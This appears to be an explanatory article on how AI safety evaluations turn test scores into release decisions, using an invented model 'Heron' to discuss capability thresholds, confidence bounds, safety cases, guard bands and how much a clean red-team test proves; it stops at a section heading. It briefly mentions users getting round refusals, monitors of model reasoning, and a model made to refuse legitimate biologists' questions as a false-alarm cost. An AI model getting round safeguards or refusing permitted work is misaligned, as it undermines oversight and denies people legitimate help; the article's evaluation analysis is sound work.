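# Evidence thresholds in AI safety evaluation, and whether strict verification delays release decisions

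## How a safety evaluation leads to a release decision

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a set of tests for whether the model could contribute to serious harm, such as biological or chemical weapons, automated attacks on computer systems, or AI systems escaping their operators' control. Developers run these tests on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and sometimes bring in outside evaluators to run more. Many large developers publish policies that name in advance the abilities that would worry them and the precautions they would then take. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists such policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

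Several steps separate a test score from a release, and much of the confusion comes from treating one step as if it settled another. This section uses an invented model, Heron, to make the steps easier to tell apart. Heron's test results are also invented, but the procedure is close to what real developers do.

### From a feared harm to a test score

The process starts with identifying a possible harm, often before the model exists. Heron's developer fears that a person with basic training in biology could use a chatbot to turn a known pathogen into a weapon. It works with outside experts to determine which steps the person would have to complete and where people without help tend to get stuck. Specialists call this analysis a threat model.

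The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer will require stronger safeguards. Heron's developer borrows its wording from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under that framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats by giving them meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI also defines a "Critical" level, for abilities that would open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

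A threshold of this sort describes what people could do with a model. Developers can't test this directly, because that would mean giving the model to novices and seeing whether they build a weapon. They use proxies instead, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three common ones. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it already judged safe enough. It can test for a single ability that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure. Or it can simulate a long stretch of the attack and measure how much further novices get with the model than without it. Automated question sets are quick to run but often give only a partial view of what a model can do. Trials with people take much longer, but their results better reflect the real risk.

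Heron's developer starts with a bottleneck. Its experts write 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures. Before anyone runs the test, the developer sets a pass mark of 50 per cent and counts any lower score as being on the safe side. OpenAI calls such a figure an "indicative threshold", a level of performance chosen in advance as a sign that a model *may* have reached a capability threshold. Heron gets 92 questions right, or 46 per cent.

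### What the score settles

Heron's score is on the safe side of the pass mark, but the model could still be over the capability threshold. To conclude from the score that it is under, the developer needs an evidentiary threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the developer accepts a claim about the model.

Two developers can use the same model, test and pass mark and still reach different answers because their evidentiary thresholds differ. The 200 questions are a sample of all those the experts might have written, and on another 200 Heron would have scored a little higher or lower. Statisticians account for this with a confidence bound. For 92 right answers out of 200, the upper 95 per cent bound is about 52 per cent, which means that if Heron's true rate were 52 per cent or more, it would score 46 per cent or lower at most about one time in twenty. A developer that requires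 only a score under 50 per cent will accept that Heron is on the safe side, but one that requires the upper bound to be under 50 per cent will not.

The bound accounts only for chance variation in sampling. If the questions are a poor proxy for what a novice needs, or if the testers prompted Heron badly, the bound is a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get from it.

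The statement that a model "stayed below the threshold" can mean either that its score was under the pass mark, which anyone with the data can check, or that the developer accepts the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which is a judgement. OpenAI writes out its capability thresholds in full and fixes its indicative thresholds before testing, but it leaves the evidentiary threshold largely to judgement. It bases its determinations on the "totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, and sets no numerical standard for that evidence.

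### Ruling out and ruling in

A safety evaluation can rule a dangerous ability out by showing that the model lacks it, or rule it in by showing that the model has it. With a perfect test, failing to show one would show the other. When developers use stand-in tests instead, each conclusion needs different evidence, and they can easily fail to establish either.

Suppose Heron had scored 80 per cent. The developer could no longer use this test to rule the ability out. It would not have ruled the ability in either, because a novice with correct written advice may still lack the skill to carry it out at the bench, and Heron may have met the answers in its training data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, contains the same point: some tests can help rule out that a model has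 reached a threshold, yet passing them does not establish that it has. ("Passing" there means that the model succeeds at the task, which is the opposite of being on the safe side of a pass mark. The vocabulary is slippery even within one company.)

A trial that fails to show a dangerous ability is just as easy to misread. Heron's developer, uneasy about that 52 per cent, pays for a trial in which forty novices attempt a harmless laboratory exercise with the same difficult steps. Twenty may use Heron and the internet, and the other twenty only the internet. Seven people finish in the Heron group and four in the other. Chance alone would give the Heron group a lead that large about one time in four, so the trial has not shown that Heron helps. The same result would also be unsurprising if Heron doubled a novice's chances of finishing, so the trial has not ruled the ability out either. The developer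 could truthfully report no statistically significant effect, and many readers would take this to mean that Heron had no effect.

A round of testing can therefore end in an adverse result, which meets the standard for ruling in; a favourable result, which meets the standard for ruling out; or an inconclusive result, which meets neither. Under the stricter standard, Heron's result is inconclusive. The developer could not show that the model was safe or that it was dangerous, so people who fear it and people who want it released can both cite the result correctly. An inconclusive result describes the evidence and leaves the model's ability unknown, though more evidence sometimes resolves the matter. OpenAI first judged that Astra, one of its 2026 models, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company concluded after further tests that it did.

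The developer's decision about Heron can be wrong in two ways. If Heron can help a novice build a weapon and the developer releases it without extra safeguards, that is a false clearance. If Heron is harmless and the developer holds it back for three months, or makes it refuse legitimate questions from biologists, that is a false alarm. Moving the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other. At 30 per cent instead of 50, fewer dangerous models would pass, but more harmless ones would fail. A longer test or a closer stand-in can reduce both errors, but takes more time and money. Both errors are hard to count afterwards, especially false alarms, because nobody finds out what users would have done with a model they never received.

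### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

If Heron belonged to OpenAI, its scores would go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", meaning further evidence, for example from specialists who try to draw out dangerous behaviour or from an outside laboratory study.

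These options roughly match the three possible results, except that a deep dive is an order for more work and does not itself settle the question. The *Preparedness Framework* does not limit how many deep dives the group may order, and it has no rule for one that is inconclusive. OpenAI reports in the later governance framework that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

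If OpenAI found that Heron had reached High, it could still release the model once it had safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it would also need such safeguards during development, even if it planned no release. Heron's safeguards might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for users who get round the refusals, and giving vetted laboratories fuller access. A Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. A lack of evidence can therefore delay a release at two points, when OpenAI assesses what the model can do and when it assesses whether the safeguards work.

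The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee provides oversight and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. On paper, then, a deadlock among the safety experts cannot hold up a release indefinitely, because Leadership can always end it. OpenAI does not specify how much evidence Leadership must have to do so.

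These arrangements date from April 2025 and are changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave the advisory group and the board committee their review and oversight roles in a three-stage process: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Each review is a gate, a point that the developer may not pass until it meets a stated condition.

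### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A score, a trial and a list of safeguards justify release only if someone explains why they are enough, and a safety case is that explanation in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Heron's safety case would open with an objective, perhaps a ceiling on the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack. (In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people as already unacceptable.) The argument would be that novices cannot get past the laboratory bottleneck even with Heron's help, or that, if they can, the safeguards stop them. The evidence would include the question set and the trial. The case would also state its scope, for instance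 that users can reach Heron only through the developer's own servers, with monitoring switched on. If the developer later wanted to publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let anyone run a copy, it would need a new case. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the people who decide on release.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that European Union rules already require companies to give their reasons for deploying a system. A safety case must do more than give reasons, because Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

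The *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, requires added safeguards before release only for systems that reach the High level, and the Safety Advisory Group may clear a model because its automated test scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. This approach and a presumption of danger should lead to the same decision about a plainly dangerous or plainly harmless model, but they differ on a model like Heron, whose results are inconclusive. A developer that must presume danger may not release such a model, whereas one following the *Preparedness Framework* has no obligation to add safeguards, unless it chooses to treat the doubt as a finding of danger, as OpenAI says it sometimes has.

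Safety cases for AI have critics, including people who work on safety cases in other industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers have adopted the term from safety engineering without much of the practice. Engineers in aerospace or nuclear power build the case from the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers tend to write the case at the end and base it mainly on having looked for problems and found none. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests without a crash are only one part of the argument. Their objection fits Heron well, since everything in its file so far comes from tests on a finished model. OpenAI accepts some of this criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September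 2026) called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. The effect of such a requirement depends heavily on what counts as demonstrating. If it means proof, Heron's developer cannot meet it, because a larger trial would tighten the confidence bound without bringing it to zero, and no trial can cover prompting methods that have not yet been discovered. Release may then be blocked for as long as the requirement stands, or somebody may allow it on weaker evidence, using a rule that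 the developer wrote down before testing or one that it makes up at the time.

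## How thresholds and pass marks are set

Heron's developer fixed its pass mark of 50 per cent before the test, so nobody could change it to suit the score. That doesn't explain why the developer chose 50 rather than 30 or 70. To justify the figure, it would have to work from the harm it fears to the ability that harm requires, then to a test of that ability, and finally to a score, allowing for whatever the test misses.

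### An attempt to derive a pass mark

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues argue that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. They try to derive thresholds of their own, most fully for cyberattacks.

The method starts by estimating the yearly harm from attacks. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success does, then adds up the results. The model's contribution is the difference between the total with its help and the total without it. Without AI help, the estimated damage from cybercrime is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

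An attack's chance of success helps show which model abilities matter. An intruder has to get into a network, move from machine to machine and take something out, and failure at any stage ends the attack. The overall chance is therefore the product of the chances at each stage, assuming the earlier stages succeeded. A model that raises the chance at one stage from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the overall chance, while one that raises it from 80 to 90 per cent increases the overall chance by only an eighth. The abilities to worry about are those that help at the stages where attackers usually fail. The result also depends heavily on guesses about each stage. For one mid-level criminal group, Anterola and colleagues estimate an overall chance of about 8 per cent, but varying the figures for just two stages moves it between 5 and 12 per cent.

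Next, they look for a test that other researchers have reproduced, that is directly relevant to the risk, and on which models don't yet score near the maximum. They choose TLO, a simulated corporate network on which a model must carry out a 32-step attack. It doesn't fully meet their criteria, because other researchers have not yet reproduced it. Scores also depend on the test conditions. On CyberGym, another cybersecurity test, the best score on the full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20 per cent, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own software.

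The lowest pass mark is the strictest possible, because a single full completion of the 32 steps would count against the model and require stronger safeguards. Each attempt has a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, because performance rose by up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens and showed no sign of levelling off. Without a fixed budget, a developer could avoid the stronger safeguards by giving the model fewer tokens.

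This pass mark is based on the observation that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, not on the harm calculation. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year, far above a reference figure of $1 billion taken from Californian law. But the law's figure applies to a single incident, while most of the $68 billion comes from very large numbers of small crimes. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. They acknowledge these limits and say the pass mark would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The calculation does provide a target for safeguards. To bring the added harm under $1 billion, restrictions on access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows.

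For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, but several later stages depend on materials and practical skill, and some of those stages have no agreed tests. A large gain in knowledge may hardly change the overall chance of success if the physical stages are still very likely to fail.

Heron's 200 questions have the same weakness. A score of 90 per cent might be harmless if novices with perfect advice would still fail at some later step, but 30 per cent might be too high if troubleshooting is the last obstacle. The developer's choice of 50 per cent is a judgement about which situation is closer to the truth, and running the test more carefully will not improve that judgement.

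### Numbers and adjectives in company frameworks

Company frameworks mostly describe the ability in words and leave the score to be set elsewhere. The table compares thresholds at three developers. The OpenAI wording (April 2025) and the Google DeepMind wording (September 2025) are as reproduced by Anterola and colleagues. The Anthropic wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

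| Threshold | Ability described | Figures in the wording | Terms left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations | None | "reasonably hardened" targets |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Helps novices create known threats | A baseline year, 2021 | "meaningful" assistance |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm | None | "sufficient" uplift, "severe scale" |
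| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | Helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm | None | "severe scale" |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Helps people with basic technical training | None | "significantly" help |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Replaces scarce specialists for a well-resourced team | Rough sizes: hundreds of specialists, millions of dollars | "functionally substitute" |
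| Anthropic, automated research | Replaces all its researchers, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Cost within a factor of 5; double the rate of progress | "plausible", "substantially" |

OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. A model could reach the first without reaching the second, for instance if few people had access to it. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to what people care about, but applying it requires estimating harm as well as testing ability, and the threshold itself doesn't include a figure for "severe scale".

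Developers give figures mainly when they describe AI research. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Critical level for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's figure is double the normal rate of progress, or two years' worth in one year. If models' effective scale normally grew ninefold each year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year, because the second year's growth multiplies the first's. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

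Even with a numerical threshold, people can disagree about whether it has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already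 crossed an early warning threshold.

Thresholds without figures can be even harder to apply. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote of its Claude Opus 4.7 model that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons. It added that many models already gave significant help on a literal reading of the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic thought that reading was a poor match for the danger it had in mind, and in May it rewrote the threshold with the stated aim of tracking that danger better. The new wording is more specific and the explanation is reasonable, but when a developer changes a threshold after models have arguably reached it, outsiders have little way to tell whether the developer corrected or relaxed it.

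Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. In February 2026, it reported that confidently ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

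### The margin for what a test misses

Developers try to set pass marks below the point of danger to leave room for error. Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tests were meant to raise a warning while a model's effective training scale was still about one-sixth of the level expected to produce the dangerous ability. A year later Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict how much ability a given increase in scale would add, so it had relied on rough predictions. By 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a vaguer standard that did not imply such precision. It required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds before release under the existing safeguards.

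The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, the EU's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. They must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain how they use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must also include a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The margin must be appropriate to the risk, but the Code doesn't specify its size. A signatory may not go ahead with a model unless it finds the risks acceptable.

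OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this Code. The framework defines severe harm with figures, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" but describes them only in words. OpenAI measures models against indicative thresholds, which it does not print alongside the tiers. The framework also calls its safety margins "appropriate", and its one example is treating a model as over a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. This rule works as a margin only if OpenAI has decided how much doubt triggers it.

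The Code's requirement for a tier that the model has not reached may also be a problem. The top cyber tier in the May 2026 framework uses the wording of the Critical level, and OpenAI later decided that Astra had reached that level. To satisfy the Code for Astra, OpenAI would need to describe an even more dangerous tier.

### Comparing a result with the limit

The verdict on Heron depended on whether its developer compared the score or the confidence bound with the pass mark. Tests of safeguards involve the same choice. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 25 per cent on the rate of harmful outcomes, and testers get 18 harmful outcomes in 100 trials. The estimated rate of 18 per cent is under the limit, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 27 per cent, so the true rate could plausibly be over the limit.

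A developer that compares only the estimate with the 25 per cent limit will pass the model. A developer that requires the whole interval to be below the limit will not pass it, and cannot fail it either if a fail requires the whole interval to be above the limit. Under this rule, 16 or fewer harmful outcomes in 100 would be a pass, 35 or more would be a fail, and anything from 17 to 34 would be inconclusive. More trials would narrow the inconclusive range.

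The verdict also depends on the type of interval and the confidence level. The interval above allows for error in both directions. A developer that cares only about underestimating the harm can use a one-sided upper bound, like the one for Heron's test score, which here is about 25.5 per cent. The model still narrowly fails, though it would now have passed with 17 harmful outcomes. If the developer lowers its confidence level from 95 to 90 per cent, the bound falls to about 24 per cent and the model passes. Each of these choices is defensible, but a developer that makes them after seeing the result can choose its verdict. The decision rule, which states what gets compared with the limit and at what confidence, therefore has to be written down before the test.

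Engineers who check whether a manufactured part meets its specification have the same problem, since every gauge has some error. The standard guidance is *JCGM 106* (2012), from the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. It separates the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is called a guard band. In the example, the tolerance limit is 25 per cent and the acceptance limit is 16 per cent, so the guard band is nine percentage points wide.

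A guard band, like any stricter pass mark, makes models over the limit less likely to pass, but it also makes models within the limit more likely to fail. Without a guard band, a model whose true rate is 30 per cent would pass about one time in six, by producing 25 or fewer harmful outcomes in 100 trials. With the band, it would pass about one time in a thousand. But a model whose true rate is 18 per cent, well within the limit, would pass only a little more than one time in three with the band.

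The band can also go on the other side of the limit. For example, some police fine drivers only when a radar reading is well over the speed limit, to guard against false accusations. The choice of side depends on which error would be worse, not on the measurement.

Guard bands work well in factories because engineers can measure a gauge's errors by calibrating it against a known standard. AI evaluators usually have no such standard for the errors that a confidence bound leaves out, such as those caused by poor prompting. A nine-point guard band offers no protection if a better attacker would have drawn 40 harmful outcomes from the model. The Code's safety margin is meant to cover this kind of error, and a developer needs both the guard band and the safety margin.

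### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 two developers released models that could complete the simulated attack on TLO, and Anterola and colleagues use them as a case study. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as High in cybersecurity, introduced safeguards for its release and started a trusted access programme. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also found that the model had discovered a previously unknown software vulnerability on its own. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under it. The company's 2025 policy had described the dangerous abilities but put off defining a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

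Anthropic did take a precaution by initially limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But it made that choice for this model, and its policy would also have permitted a different one. With a formal threshold, outsiders can know beforehand what a given result should lead to and check afterwards whether it did.

The institute's April report gave Mythos Preview three completions in ten attempts, but Anterola and colleagues use a count of six from a more recent evaluation. GPT-5.5 made two in ten. On the April figure the two models are practically level, because if they were equally capable and had made five completions between them, Mythos Preview would have at least three of the five half the time. Six against two looks more decisive, but equally capable models would produce a lead that large for Mythos Preview about one time in twelve. Ten attempts each are too few to support the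 claim that Mythos Preview "substantially exceeds" GPT-5.5 on this test. The case study doesn't depend on that claim, since on either count both models had completed the attack at least once and would have triggered the safeguards under the proposed rule.

The rule used by Anterola and colleagues is meant to stop a single lucky attempt from deciding the verdict, but it does not. It requires the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they use, the lower bound is above zero whenever there is at least one completion. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a bound of about 0.25 per cent. The rule therefore gives the same verdicts as simply requiring one completion.

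With a limit above zero, the confidence bound could change the result. At 5 per cent, GPT-5.5's two completions would be inconclusive, because its lower bound is about 2.5 per cent. Mythos Preview would be over the limit, with a lower bound of about 26 per cent on the later count and 7 per cent on the April one. Anterola and colleagues considered a 5 per cent limit but rejected it, arguing that any particular value above zero is harder to defend than zero. A better argument for their rule is that no model completes a 32-step intrusion by guessing. One genuine success shows that the model has the ability, even if it is little evidence of how often the model would succeed, so the rule could be stated without a confidence bound.

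### Pachocki's proposal for a limit on prediction error

All the thresholds so far depend on somebody having thought of the relevant danger. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for a different kind of threshold, with shared limits on AI development based partly on how well a model predicts text.

During pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Perplexity measures how poorly the model does this on text held back from training, so a lower figure is better. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity. Assuming this is the natural logarithm, a value of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, was at about that level. GPT-4 was at about 0.91, and a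 model at about 0.76 started producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50 per cent, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other metrics, and on what they must achieve before going beyond it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The limit would come with a stated condition for continuing, or resumption standard, which many capability thresholds lack. Pachocki gives no value for the first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also leaves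 open how to measure the safety milestone and who would verify it.

Developers can measure perplexity without first working out what a model might be used for, so a limit on it could apply before anyone had written a test for a new danger. Pachocki points out that the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are of little use on modern models, but he expects prediction error to remain informative.

The drawback of a perplexity limit is its much weaker link to any particular harm. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values, so a limit of 0.70 would rest on an extrapolation from a handful of earlier models. Nobody knows the lowest possible value, either. He expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so equal reductions in perplexity would not be equally safe.

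Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, including training models to reason at length before they answer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score on OpenAI's own graph, though they were released almost three years apart. An industry-wide perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI's models learned to do between the two releases. This is a strong reason to include the proposal's "other measurements", which Pachocki does not specify.

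Comparisons between companies would be harder still. The score depends on the text used and on how a developer divides it into tokens, and Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For now, a shared limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code, which outsiders can't use to test another model. Pachocki believes that developers can find transferable measures if they commit to transparency.

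## How much a clean test result proves

Heron's 200 questions tested what the model could do. A developer also has to test whether the model's safeguards hold, usually by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it complies. Even if the model never complies during the test, its true rate of harmful outputs may still be above zero.

Suppose Heron's developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests and then sends it 520 of them, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public set. Heron refuses every one.

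### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that Heron gives a harmful output to a request of this kind. If the requests are independent, the probability that it gives no harmful output in n of them is (1 − p)^n. Heron would pass all 520 requests only about 0.5 per cent of the time if its true rate were 1 per cent, and 59 per cent of the time if it were 0.1 per cent. The clean result is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1 per cent but very little evidence against a rate of 0.1 per cent.

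The upper 95 per cent bound is the failure rate p at which a test of n prompts would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean result. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58 per cent and the exact calculation gives 0.57 per cent, or one in 174.

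James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors' attention in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications. They recommended using the rule for more than 30 cases. With 30 cases and no complications, it gives an upper 95 per cent confidence limit of 10 per cent for the complication rate, compared with an exact figure of 9.5 per cent.

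The rule of three gives a one-sided bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which at 95 per cent confidence raises the rule to about 3.7/n and Heron's bound to 0.71 per cent.

A more common formula, the score plus or minus about two standard errors, fails completely when a test finds no harmful outputs. It relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. With no harmful outputs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. That would imply the model is perfectly safe, whether the test used five prompts or 520. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions each. They were unreliable at small sizes, while Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible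 intervals remained reliable. Heron's Wilson interval has an upper limit of about 0.73 per cent.

### How many prompts a test needs

A developer can do the same arithmetic before testing to find out how much a clean result would prove. Kaur (2026) does this for a range of harm rates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and readers can check the main figures with a calculator.

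Suppose a developer clears any model that produces no harmful outputs in a test of n prompts. If a model produces them at an unacceptable rate p, the chance of clearing it by mistake is (1 − p)^n. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent takes 299 prompts when p is 1 per cent and 2,995 when p is 0.1 per cent. The number of prompts needed grows about tenfold each time p falls tenfold. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a model passes.

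| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 | 0.5 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 | under 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

Requiring a clean result also produces false alarms. Suppose a harmful-output rate of 1 per cent is unacceptable but 0.5 per cent is acceptable. A model with a 0.5 per cent rate would get through 299 prompts without a harmful output only about 22 per cent of the time, so the developer would hold back an acceptable model nearly four times in five. A longer test that allows a few failures works much better. With 2,000 prompts and up to 12 harmful outputs allowed, the developer would clear the unacceptable model about 4 per cent of the time and hold back the acceptable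 one about 21 per cent of the time.

### The likelihood ratio

A clean result favours safety only to the extent that an acceptable model is more likely to produce it than a dangerous one. The likelihood ratio measures this. Write p for the dangerous model's harm rate and rp for the acceptable model's, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. The dangerous model passes cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n and the acceptable one with probability (1 − rp)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives Kaur's formula:

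[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 means strong evidence of safety. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that the model was dangerous before the test gives the odds after it. With 520 prompts, a dangerous rate of 1 per cent and r at one-half, the ratio is about 0.07. If the developer started with even odds, the chance that Heron is dangerous falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. With a dangerous rate of 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to about 44 per cent. How small a ratio the developer should require depends on how harmful each of the two errors would be.

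The answer also depends heavily on r. Kaur mostly uses one-half because safety reports often claim to have halved a rate. For the 1 per cent case, setting r at 0.1 changes the ratio from 0.07 to about 0.009, which is eight times stronger evidence. Setting it at 0.9 raises the ratio to 0.59, which is hardly evidence at all. Heron and its test are the same in each case, and only the developer's question changes. A clean test distinguishes a dangerous model from a much safer one far better than from a slightly safer one.

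Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output in the same test. For 520 prompts and r at one-half, the two are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is about 0.13 per cent. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate and weaker below it. The abstract describes this as a clean sheet "outweighing" a failure, which is a little misleading because the two results don't always support opposite conclusions. At a dangerous rate of 1 per cent, a dangerous model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence that the model is acceptable, though weaker than a clean result. One harmful output is evidence that the model is dangerous only when the dangerous rate is below about 0.27 per cent.

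None of this applies to the claim that a model *cannot* produce a certain output. As with the simulated attack on TLO, one genuine success would disprove the claim, but a clean result is only very weak evidence for it.

### Eight test suites and the limit for rare harms

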